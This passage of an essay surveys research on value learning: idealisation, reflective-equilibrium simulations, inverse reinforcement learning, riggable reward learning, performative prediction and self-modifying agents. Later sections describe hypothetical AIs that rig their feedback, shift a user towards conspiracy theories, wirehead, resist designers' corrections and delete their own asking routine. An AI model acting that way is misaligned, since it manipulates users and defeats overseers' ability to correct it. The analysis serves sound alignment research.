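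It is circular to choose an idealisation procedure by appealing to the opinions a person would have after idealisation, because those opinions depend on the procedure. Requiring the procedure to produce someone who endorses it, which would be a kind of fixed point, is too weak a test. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could sincerely say that the brainwashing showed them what matters.

Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop idealizing. If the standard is what ten copies of Alice would conclude after a thousand years, one can ask why it isn't a hundred copies and a billion years.

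Carlsmith guesses that people's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started, though he allows that all these procedures might lead to the same place, in which case the choice between them wouldn't matter. He expects at least partial agreement, since hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, and doing either would therefore be a mistake by nearly all of their standards. Where his idealised selves differ, he thinks people have to choose what to value and can treat their idealised selves as advisers. He would say the same even if every procedure agreed, because someone who learned that all his idealised selves were cruel could still refuse to follow them.

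Christiano, whose own proposal relied on an imagined deliberation, replied that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good but is still a useful guide. He suggested that people can take small steps, endorsing the next one at each stage, and begin with obvious improvements such as removing the threat of extinction. He expected the easy steps to run out soon, leaving hard questions about which further idealisations are best.

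### How often simulated reasoners agree

Reflective equilibrium is a well-known method for refining moral views. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and adjusts both the judgments and the principles until they agree. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference, and to John Rawls, who named it and brought it into ethics.

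Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. A reasoner has a set of commitments C, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory T, which is a small set of principles. It gives each combination a score,

Z = α_A · A + α_S · S + α_F · F,

where A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S how much the theory implies from how few principles, and F how faithful the commitments are to the ones the reasoner started with. The three weights add up to 1. The reasoner picks the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. It always reaches a fixed point, because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score.

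Their main example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. A reasoner that starts by accepting 3, 4 and 5 adopts sentence 1 as its theory. One that starts with 2, 3, 4 and 5, which contradict each other, gives up 2 and reaches the same result. But a reasoner that starts with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 could build its theory on either sentence 1 or sentence 2. The two options score equally well, so the reasoner has no grounds for preferring either, and the program chooses at random. The same starting point can therefore lead the reasoner to accept 4 and reject 6 if the program picks sentence 1, or the reverse if it picks sentence 2.

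Beisbart and colleagues then ran the model from 500 random sets of commitments. In 95% of runs, the fixed point had the highest score available from that start. In 75% of those, it was also a full equilibrium, meaning that the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random in their four worked examples, the figures were 88% and 65%. So these reasoners usually do well by their own standards. The results don't show whether two reasoners would end up agreeing, because each score depends on the reasoner's own starting commitments.

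Andreas Freivogel, a philosopher at the University of Bern, used the same model in 2023 to test agreement between reasoners. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments about seven sentences and ran the model from two random starting points in each, 26,000 in all. The model reached at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of them. From 77% of these it could reach only one, while from the other 23% random choices between equally good steps could lead the same reasoner to different full equilibria. In 2,444 networks, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two reasoners reached the same one in 648 (27%) of those networks.

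Reasoners who didn't reach the same equilibrium often moved closer together. Freivogel called two sets of commitments compatible if a reasoner could accept both without contradiction. Among the pairs he compared, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. But 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible.

In a second experiment, he took 30 networks and started the model in each one from all 2,186 sets of commitments that didn't contain both a sentence and its negation. In a typical network, 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, and together they reached only 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore eliminated most positions. But in every network, each of the seven sentences was in some equilibrium and its negation was in another, so reasoners who had reflected perfectly well could still disagree about any of the sentences.

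*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports a similar result from a different model. Every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria, even with many restrictions on how individuals could deliberate.

The 27% is not an estimate for human beings. Freivogel's reasoners start from random commitments, whereas people share an evolutionary history and much of their culture. His reasoners also never talk to each other. On the other hand, a real moral question involves many more than seven sentences, which creates more opportunities for ties. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of the method with over a hundred elements, which would allow more than 10^47 possible positions. He also found that reasoners agreed more often when the model gave more weight to systematic theories.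 A designer could therefore increase agreement by raising that weight, but choosing it is the kind of value judgment that Carlsmith describes.

### When a person is uncertain at every level

Alice might treat the rival ideals as hypotheses and give each a probability. She then needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty, such as picking the option with the highest expected value. But she may be unsure of the rule too, and unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. Some philosophers think this regress makes the approach pointless. The economist Philip Trammell proves that the regress converges under certain conditions.

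In his example, an option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Alice gives a probability of one half to each of two rules for valuing it. The first takes the expected value, which is 0.5, and the second is more cautious and averages the expected value with the worst case, which gives 0.25. She then applies the same two rules to her uncertainty between these answers, then to her uncertainty between the new answers, and so on.

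| Level | Expected-value rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.016 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

The gap between the two answers shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both approach 1/3. Alice can prove this without working through infinitely many levels, and she never has to decide which rule is right.

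The theorem requires that Alice consider only finitely many rules, that each rule give an answer in every case, and that all the values be on one common scale. The philosopher William MacAskill had described a case in which rescaling the values after each level makes two options swap places forever, and Trammell's common scale rules this out. Every rule must also compromise, which means that when the answers at one level differ, its own answer lies strictly between the lowest and the highest. The range of answers then shrinks at every level.

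A range can keep shrinking without narrowing to a single point. If the first level removed a quarter of the range, the next a ninth of what remained, the next a sixteenth, and so on, the range would never shrink below half its original size. Trammell rules this out by requiring that Alice use the same rules at every level and that small changes in the answers at one level cause only small changes at the next. He also proves a version without these two requirements, in which the levels continue beyond all the finite ones.

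The need for compromise is the most restrictive condition. Suppose one option has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, while another is certain to be worth 0.0001. Alice has 99% confidence in the expected-value rule and 1% in a rule that considers only the worst case. The worst-case rule gives the first option a value of 0 at every level, so its value under the expected-value rule falls from 0.99 at the first level to 0.98 at the second and below 0.0001 by the 917th. Alice therefore ends up preferring the nearly worthless option because of a 1% doubt. If she also takes seriously a rule that considers only the best case, the range never shrinks. Trammell admits that he can't fully dismiss such rules.

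Even where the theorem applies, the limit depends on the probabilities Alice started with. If she had assigned the expected-value rule a probability of 90% instead of 50%, the limit in the first example would be about 0.45 instead of 0.33. Offered an alternative worth 0.4, the two versions of Alice would make opposite choices, even though both had followed the regress to its end. Trammell's result is valuable because it shows each person a definite way to act on their own uncertainty, but it doesn't give people who start with different probabilities a reason to converge.

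### A shared direction

Dearnaley replies that a clear direction of improvement is enough, because an AI can approach two similar ideals at once until it gets near them.

Suppose two ideals lie in a plane, A at (1, 0.2) and B at (1, −0.2), and the AI starts at (0, 0), 1.02 from each. As it moves right, it gets closer to both, until at (1, 0) it is 0.2 from each. From there, it can't move closer to one ideal without moving away from the other, because the two distances already add up to 0.4, the distance between A and B, and no point in the plane has a smaller sum. At (1, 0.1), for example, the AI is 0.1 from A and 0.3 from B.

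By then the AI has removed about 80% of its original error, whichever ideal is correct. A wrong choice at the fork would undo only part of this progress. If the AI went all the way to A when B was correct, it would finish 0.4 from B, having started 1.02 away.

This result depends on the ideals being close together compared with their distance from the start. If A and B were at (1, 5) and (1, −5), moving right to (1, 0) would reduce the AI's distance from each only from 5.10 to 5. With more than two ideals, we can picture a rubber band stretched around them all. From any point outside the band, the AI can get closer to every ideal by heading for the nearest point on the band, but from a point inside, every move takes it further from at least one.

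Dearnaley's reply is therefore strongest when the AI's present utility function has features that are faults under every plausible ideal, such as indifference to torture. Carlsmith expects that his idealised selves would agree about bricks and cats, which supports the view that such faults exist. Freivogel's simulations give less reason to expect agreement on finer questions, since his equilibria included both answers to every one.

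Dearnaley says that an AI at the fork needs some further way to decide whether one ideal is better or both are equally good, and that this could be very hard to compute. The AI could also stay at (1, 0) and leave the choice to people, much as Yudkowsky wanted his AI to leave options open where people's wishes diverge. Dearnaley compares the choice to one in technology, where engineers often commit to a design before they know which is best, and sometimes go back and try another. An AI could do the same only if it still treated B as a possibility after choosing A, instead of adopting A as its utility function.

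## Whether feedback brings each revision closer to the ideal

London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to do better if it refines its values before it acts. This gives an AI that treats its utility function as provisional a reason to keep examining it. But the agent judges what is better by its own standards, which may be wrong. Whether refinement leads towards U* depends on the feedback that drives it and on whether the agent can change that feedback.

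### The expected gain from refining values

London and Mohseni begin with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can share it in a way that suits both. In the model, refining an option means distinguishing ways of carrying it out and valuing each one.

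Suppose an agent splits an option A into two versions and finds that they are worth u_1 and u_2. Let q be the probability that it would end up with the first version if it took A without choosing between them. London and Mohseni require that the agent's present valuation satisfy

U_0(A) = E[q u_1 + (1 − q) u_2],

where E is the average over everything the agent thinks it might discover. This is van Fraassen's reflection principle applied to values instead of probabilities. The agent must also consider it possible that the two versions differ in value. Refining its best option then has a strictly positive expected gain, because the better of two versions is worth at least as much as any average of them, and more if they differ.

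For example, suppose the best option open to Alice's assistant is a vegetable dinner. The assistant expects her to value either roasted or steamed vegetables at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, but doesn't know which she prefers. Dinner is worth 0.6 on average if the assistant picks at random, and 0.8 if it finds out her preference first.

The result extends to repeated refinement, with the expected value of the best option rising each time. If each refinement also incurs a fixed loss, and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue until the next gain is smaller than the loss. For example, if the gains are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and each refinement loses 0.04, the agent should refine three times and stop. Its gains then total 0.35 and its losses 0.12, and all further refinements together would gain another 0.05 before losses. A rational agent may therefore stop before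 its values have converged, even if they would have converged on the right ones.

The theorem doesn't connect the agent's expectations to U*. Suppose the assistant judges recipes by their photographs, which have nothing to do with what Alice enjoys. It still expects to gain 0.2, and after choosing the recipe with the better photograph, it believes it has. Measured by U*, it has gained nothing. London and Mohseni set aside changes in an agent's basic preferences and model only a more precise understanding of what it already values. An agent with bad basic values could meet all their conditions and get better at pursuing those values.

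### Valuations that settle in the wrong place

The theorem concerns the agent's best option, whose expected value rises as the agent discovers better versions. The valuation of a fixed option behaves differently. If the reflection condition holds at every stage, the agent's valuation of A is always equal to the average of what it expects that valuation to be next. In symbols,

E[U_(n+1)(A) | everything known at stage n] = U_n(A).

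Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale whose values stay within fixed bounds converges with probability 1.

The proof resembles the argument that traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' market would profit from any price that kept swinging between two levels. Under the reflection condition, nobody can expect an overall profit from trading at the agent's valuations, and the bounds limit the loss that could offset the gains from each swing. The valuation therefore can't swing back and forth forever. The bounds are necessary because a valuation that moved up or down by 1 on each toss of a fair coin would satisfy the reflection condition but never settle.

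Convergence doesn't make the limit correct, as Pólya's urn illustrates. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The red share is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next draw equals its current value. If two of three balls are red, for instance, the share rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages 2/3. The share converges with probability 1, but its limit is random. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls, and after n draws every number from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely, so the limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

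An assistant could reproduce the urn by accident. Suppose it serves vegetables with a probability equal to the weight it gives them, Alice eats whatever it serves, and it counts each dinner as evidence that she likes that kind. If the correct weight is 0.9, the assistant's weight has only a 20% chance of settling within 0.1 of it. The first few dinners matter most. If eight of the first ten happen to be vegetables, the weight is 0.75, and its limit will probably be between about 0.6 and 0.9. By the thousandth dinner, the assistant appears to have learned something, because one more meal changes the weight by less than 0.001.

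### When Bayesian learning finds the truth

A good learner can produce the same numbers as the urn. Suppose a statistician tosses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After r heads in n tosses, the statistician should give the next toss a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. This is also the urn's red share after r red draws out of n, and any given sequence is as likely from the coin as from the urn. But the statistician's estimate converges to the coin's actual bias, which existed before the first toss, while the urn's share converges to a value that wasn't fixed beforehand. An assistant therefore can't tell from its revision history whether it is learning about Alice or reinforcing its early guesses unless it also knows whether she chose the dinners.

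If she did, an assistant with a finite list of hypotheses about her would become certain of the true one, provided that it gave the true one a probability above zero and the others predicted different evidence. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables at 60% of dinners, and the assistant's only other hypothesis is that she chooses them at 40%. If it starts at even odds and sees her choose vegetables at 60 of 100 dinners, the odds in favour of the true hypothesis rise to about 3,300 to 1.

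When the truth isn't on the list, the assistant typically becomes certain of the hypothesis that predicts the evidence least badly. Statisticians measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/h(x)),

where p(x) is the true probability of each observation x and h(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. Suppose Alice slightly prefers vegetables and chooses them 55% of the time. The assistant considers only that she strongly prefers vegetables and chooses them 90% of the time, or that she slightly prefers ice cream and chooses vegetables 40% of the time. The divergences are 0.41 and 0.05. If she chooses vegetables at 11 of the first 20 dinners, the odds are already more than 1,300 to 1 that she prefers ice cream. More dinners only make the assistant more confident of this.

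The assistant's beliefs may also never settle. If Alice chooses vegetables exactly half the time, but the assistant considers only the possibilities that she chooses them 40% or 60% of the time, each dinner multiplies or divides its odds by 1.5. Over time, it will swing endlessly between near certainty that she prefers vegetables and near certainty that she prefers ice cream. This is consistent with Doob's theorem, which applies because a Bayesian's probabilities are a bounded martingale. The theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1 only by the assistant's own probabilities, which give no chance to Alice choosing vegetables half the time in the long run.

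### What behaviour cannot reveal

If two hypotheses predict exactly the same behaviour, more evidence doesn't change the assistant's relative confidence in them. The ideal utility function is identifiable if an unlimited amount of the available kind of evidence could single it out.

Alice's behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent what she wants by a reward function R and how she pursues it by a planner p, which turns R into her behaviour π = p(R). Even an AI that could predict everything Alice does would know only π. For every reward function there is some planner that produces her behaviour from it, so the AI can't rule out any reward function without assumptions about her planner. Its regret could then be at least half of the worst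 possible, whatever it does on her behalf.

People usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and prove that three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- Alice wants nothing, and just behaves as she does.
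- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and succeeds perfectly.
- She wants only to avoid doing what she does, and always fails.

Any explanation of her behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into any of these three. The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

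If the pair (p, R) explains Alice's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which she hates everything she seems to love and consistently fails to avoid it. The two explanations are about equally long. An AI that considered them equally likely would give every action an expected value of zero and have no reason to do anything for her.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every human bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to specify that this effect is a mistake, but that paying more for better-tasting chocolate is not.

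This part of the argument is weaker, because a sensible explanation of Alice may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate her complicated behaviour. Physics also allows absurd explanations, such as a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists have done well by looking for simple laws. But preferring short explanations doesn't solve the problem of reversed signs, because even if (p, R) is the shortest explanation, (−p, −R) is about as short.

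Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must supply "normative assumptions", which an AI could not learn from behaviour alone. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would settle the sign of their utility function. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake.

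de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a more hopeful view of how far a few assumptions could go. Values have a structure, because people want many things for the sake of others. If Miriam gets a flu shot, an AI can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. It can also infer that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, without ever having seen that person near a scorpion. An AI could therefore learn about values that people have never had a chance to express, including their attitudes towards new kinds of catastrophe.

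This approach makes good use of limited evidence, but it assumes that people are roughly rational. If we reverse the sign of every value we attribute to Miriam, she wants flu and gets vaccinated by mistake, yet her values are just as coherent. De Font-Reaulx accepts that behaviour underdetermines values, and asks what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

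Another approach is to learn people's mistakes along with their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this still requires assuming some limits on the kinds of mistakes people make. Designers could list the known biases, but an AI would misread people wherever the list was incomplete.

### Learning from imperfect choices

The most common assumption in practice is Boltzmann rationality, under which people make random mistakes but make worse mistakes less often. The probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β U(c)), where a larger β means more reliable choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream 73% of the time. If β is 1, her utility for vegetables is about 1 higher than for ice cream. If β is 2, it is about 0.5 higher. If β is −1, she tends to choose what she likes less, and her utility for ice cream is about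 1 higher. Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in utility, so a designer can infer which food she prefers only by assuming whether β is positive or negative.

The AI can infer how strongly she prefers vegetables from how often she chooses ice cream by mistake. If she never chose ice cream, the AI would learn that she preferred vegetables but not by how much. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes people who always choose the best action.

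In tasks with several steps, another ambiguity remains even when β is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes rewards that differ by a "potential", a number attached to each situation. The person's best behaviour stays the same if we add the number for the present situation to the reward and subtract the discounted average of the numbers for the situations that follow. No amount of data from that setting can separate the two rewards. But the best behaviour under each may differ in a new setting where the same actions lead to different situations, so an AI that learned from Alice at home could serve her badly when she travels. Watching her in several settings would remove part of the ambiguity.

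People are also still discovering what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) describes someone who tries many genres of film before finding that they enjoy thrillers most. An observer sees which films the person watches but not how much they enjoy them. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, it can learn to recommend thrillers by copying the person's latest choice. But it can't learn the reward function, because someone who watches thrillers nearly all the time may think comedies are almost as good or may hate them. For any method of predicting the reward function, there is a learner for whom the method's average error doesn't shrink to zero.

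This is enough for low regret while thrillers are available, but not if the service loses its thrillers and has to choose between comedies and documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a Boltzmann-rational person whose estimates of their own enjoyment converge to the truth. Such a person still watches comedies occasionally, at a rate that depends on how good the comedies are. By matching these rates, the observer can recover the whole reward function if it knows β and fixes the sum of the rewards in advance.

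These results show that the problem can be solved under specific assumptions, but the AI may get no warning if those assumptions are wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method with the wrong model of behaviour still produces a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the person's own. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which errors several common models can tolerate, and concludes that eliminating ambiguity and misspecification is unrealistic outside very narrow domains.

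### Riggable learning

An agent that learns its values while acting on them may also be able to choose what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who treats the answer as final. Someone who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while someone who wants to be a doctor gets a reward of only 1 for becoming one.

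If the parents are sure to agree, the child's question only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it can choose its own values by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother because bankers get more reward. This process is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. The child would still ask its mother if doing so lowered its reward by 1 under both reward functions, since 9 is more than 1, even though neither set of values justifies that loss.

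The reflection condition doesn't rule this out. Once the child has decided to ask its mother, it correctly expects to want to be a banker. Its valuations are a martingale whether it plans to ask its mother or its father. In an unriggable process, the expected result must be the same for every plan.

An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that swaps the two rewards but not the sides, so that it gets the reward if its side loses. The reward for a white win and the reward for a black win each still have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent flips the switch anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

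Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid, where each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and the agent had to walk to a parent to ask. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with one that pursued whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the agent knows | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Correct reward of the other learner |
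|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks its father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent avoids asking because it already knows what it would learn. Until it asks, it gives the banker goal a weight of one half, so a reward of 10 under that goal counts as 5, which is more than the reward of 1 it would expect after asking.

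The more successful learner illustrates a general remedy, which is to define the reward function so that the AI can't influence it. If designers tell an AI to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now, the AI can write its own. Designers can prevent this by telling it to maximise what somebody would have written had the AI never been switched on. Nothing the AI writes can change that function, so it can only gather evidence about what the function would have been.

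However, this remedy also excludes whatever people learn after the AI is switched on. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. This conflicts with the hope that people will correct the AI as they discover its mistakes.

### People whose preferences respond to the AI

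An AI can also rig its feedback by changing the people who give it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want his AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

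Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and convert him back if he ever loses interest. Retraining the AI periodically may not help, because Bob will say each time that he wants to stay as he is, which keeps the process at a fixed point that the AI helped to create.

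Fixing the right values in advance doesn't necessarily protect them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet, after which he has different values and is constantly unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows an action only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing, which rules out every action in Bob's case.

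We can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate. Suppose the same numbers described piano lessons, which Bob hated at first and later loved. Many people would then want the AI to persist. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story this way can reverse people's judgments without changing the formal problem, so even an AI that knows exactly how its actions would change Bob may be unable to identify U*.

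### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback in predictive systems. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the results, the new model will again change how customers behave. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

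Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data change when the model changes. The number γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. The number β (unrelated to the β in Boltzmann rationality) limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction and Banach's theorem applies.

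If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less. No model is stable in this case, because every prediction leads to an outcome that differs from it. If the model predicts 1, retraining changes its prediction to 0, and the next round changes it back to 1, and so on forever.

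A simple rule shows what the condition means for value learning. Let x_n be the amount of alarming news that an assistant thinks people want, and therefore supplies. People want 1 when nobody has influenced them, and each unit they receive raises what they want by s. The assistant sets its next estimate to whatever people now want:

x_(n+1) = 1 + s x_n.

With the usual squared-error loss, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of s, so retraining converges when s is between −1 and 1. With s = 0.5, an assistant that starts at the correct value of 1 moves to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, and settles at 2. With s = 1.2, it moves to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, passes 30 by the tenth round and keeps growing. In practice, a limit such as the number of hours in a day would eventually stop the growth.

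When s is 0.5, the process meets every condition of the theorem but settles at twice what people originally wanted. In general, it settles at 1/(1 − s) times the original value, which is 1.11 times for s = 0.1 and 10 times for s = 0.9. At that point, the assistant's estimate matches people's current wishes exactly, so their feedback shows no error.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model is close to the model with the lowest loss if the influence is weak enough. But the loss measures how well a model predicts people after it has influenced them, so the loss can fall because the model has made them more predictable. In one of their examples, the correct setting without any influence would be 0.2. With an influence of strength 0.2, the stable setting is 0.25 and the setting with the lowest loss is 0.33, so minimizing the loss would take the model further from where people started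 than finding a stable point would.

Retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can prevent some of the instability. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that this method converges for a broader class of problems. Suppose people tire of alarming news, so that s is −1. The ordinary rule then alternates between 1 and 0. An assistant that uses the average of its last two rounds settles at 0.5, but that is the stable point of the ordinary rule, not the 1 that people originally wanted.

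To recover that figure, the assistant has to estimate its own influence. If s is 0.5, it could notice early on that people want 1.5 when it supplies 1, and 1.75 when it supplies 1.5. The extra half unit raises what they want by a quarter of a unit, so the assistant can infer that s is 0.5 and that they would want 1 without any alarming news. If it waits until it has settled at 2, it sees only people who want 2, though it could still experiment by supplying less for a while.

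Such an experiment works only if people change back. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two times produces the same data, whatever happened in between. Carroll and colleagues also consider people who can't return to their earlier preferences. If alarming news has changed people permanently, withdrawing it shows only what they want now. The best evidence of what they used to want is then whatever somebody recorded before they started using the assistant.

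## How self-modification can break convergence

In the examples of the news assistant and the bank, people change but the updating rule stays the same. An agent that can rewrite its own code could also change the rule, or the utility function that the rule is supposed to improve. Dearnaley's argument depends on this ability, because the AI repeatedly replaces its own utility function. The result of these replacements depends first on how the agent judges them.

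### Judging by the present or the future utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, one command would replace the agent's utility function with a function that gives every situation the highest value, 1.

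Whether the agent types the command depends on which utility function it uses to rate later games, and on whether it predicts that the command would change how it plays. Suppose it wins half its games when it tries and almost none when it doesn't care. If a win is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per game, its discounted total can be at most 100.

| Agent | Rates later games by | Expects to play after the command | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
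|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will then have | Makes no difference | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | As well as now | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Badly | 50 | About 0 |

The hedonistic agent types the command that sets its utility to the maximum. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is the best policy for such an agent in any environment. Afterwards the agent has no reason to win at chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving maximum utility, which could make it hard to stop.

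The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it predicts its later moves as if the command had no effect on them. It is equally indifferent to every other change to itself, so it might damage its own circuits by accident.

The realistic agent doesn't change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by that function. Suppose the agent considered a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, the new policy would have a lower expected value than the old one, so the agent wouldn't switch. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, if the rewrite doesn't make its choices worse.

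Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent of this kind won't modify its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and that nothing in the environment can read or rewrite its program. Everitt and colleagues drop the first assumption. This matters because under it even an ignorant agent would leave itself alone, but only because it saw nothing to gain.

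Neither result rules out that the agent will tamper with its evidence. A realistic chess agent wouldn't change its wish for reward, but it might hack the chess program so that it gave reward for lost games. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, but it may not have known that driving there would do so.

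### Stability without improvement

The hedonistic agent's utility functions converge after a single revision, to a function that gives good and bad actions the same utility. The realistic agent's also converge, because U_n equals U_0 for every n. This is the best possible result if U_0 is already the ideal, but if U_0 has an error of 0.2, the error will still be 0.2 after a thousand opportunities to revise it. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent will also resist designers who try to correct the error.

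They add that a realistic agent would want to switch off any learning process that would replace its utility function. Suppose Alice's assistant gives vegetables a utility of 0.6 and ice cream 0.4, because it thinks there is a 60% chance that she prefers vegetables. If it asks her, its program will install a new utility function that gives 1 to the dinner she names and 0 to the other. The assistant judges this plan by its current utilities. If it doesn't ask, it serves vegetables, worth 0.6. If it asks, it has a 60% chance of serving vegetables, worth 0.6, and a 40% chance of serving ice cream, worth 0.4, for an average of 0.52. It therefore prefers not to ask, and would delete the part of its program that makes it ask.

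Dewey's version of value learning avoids this. The agent keeps a pool of possible utility functions and rates each possible history h, meaning everything it has done and observed, by

u(h) = Σ P(U | h) U(h),

where P(U | h) is the probability of U given the evidence in that history. *Learning what to value* in this way might look like changing one's utility function, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that u is a single function that never changes. Only the evidence does. An assistant that uses u gains by asking Alice while it is unsure, so it has a reason to keep the part of its program that asks.

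Hibbard draws a similar distinction for beliefs. An agent choosing a better way to predict the world has to check which method best fits what it has already observed. It can't use its old predictions to forecast which method will do better, because those forecasts contain the errors it wants to correct. Dearnaley's Bayesian comparison of U and U′ similarly treats past evidence as relevant to goals.

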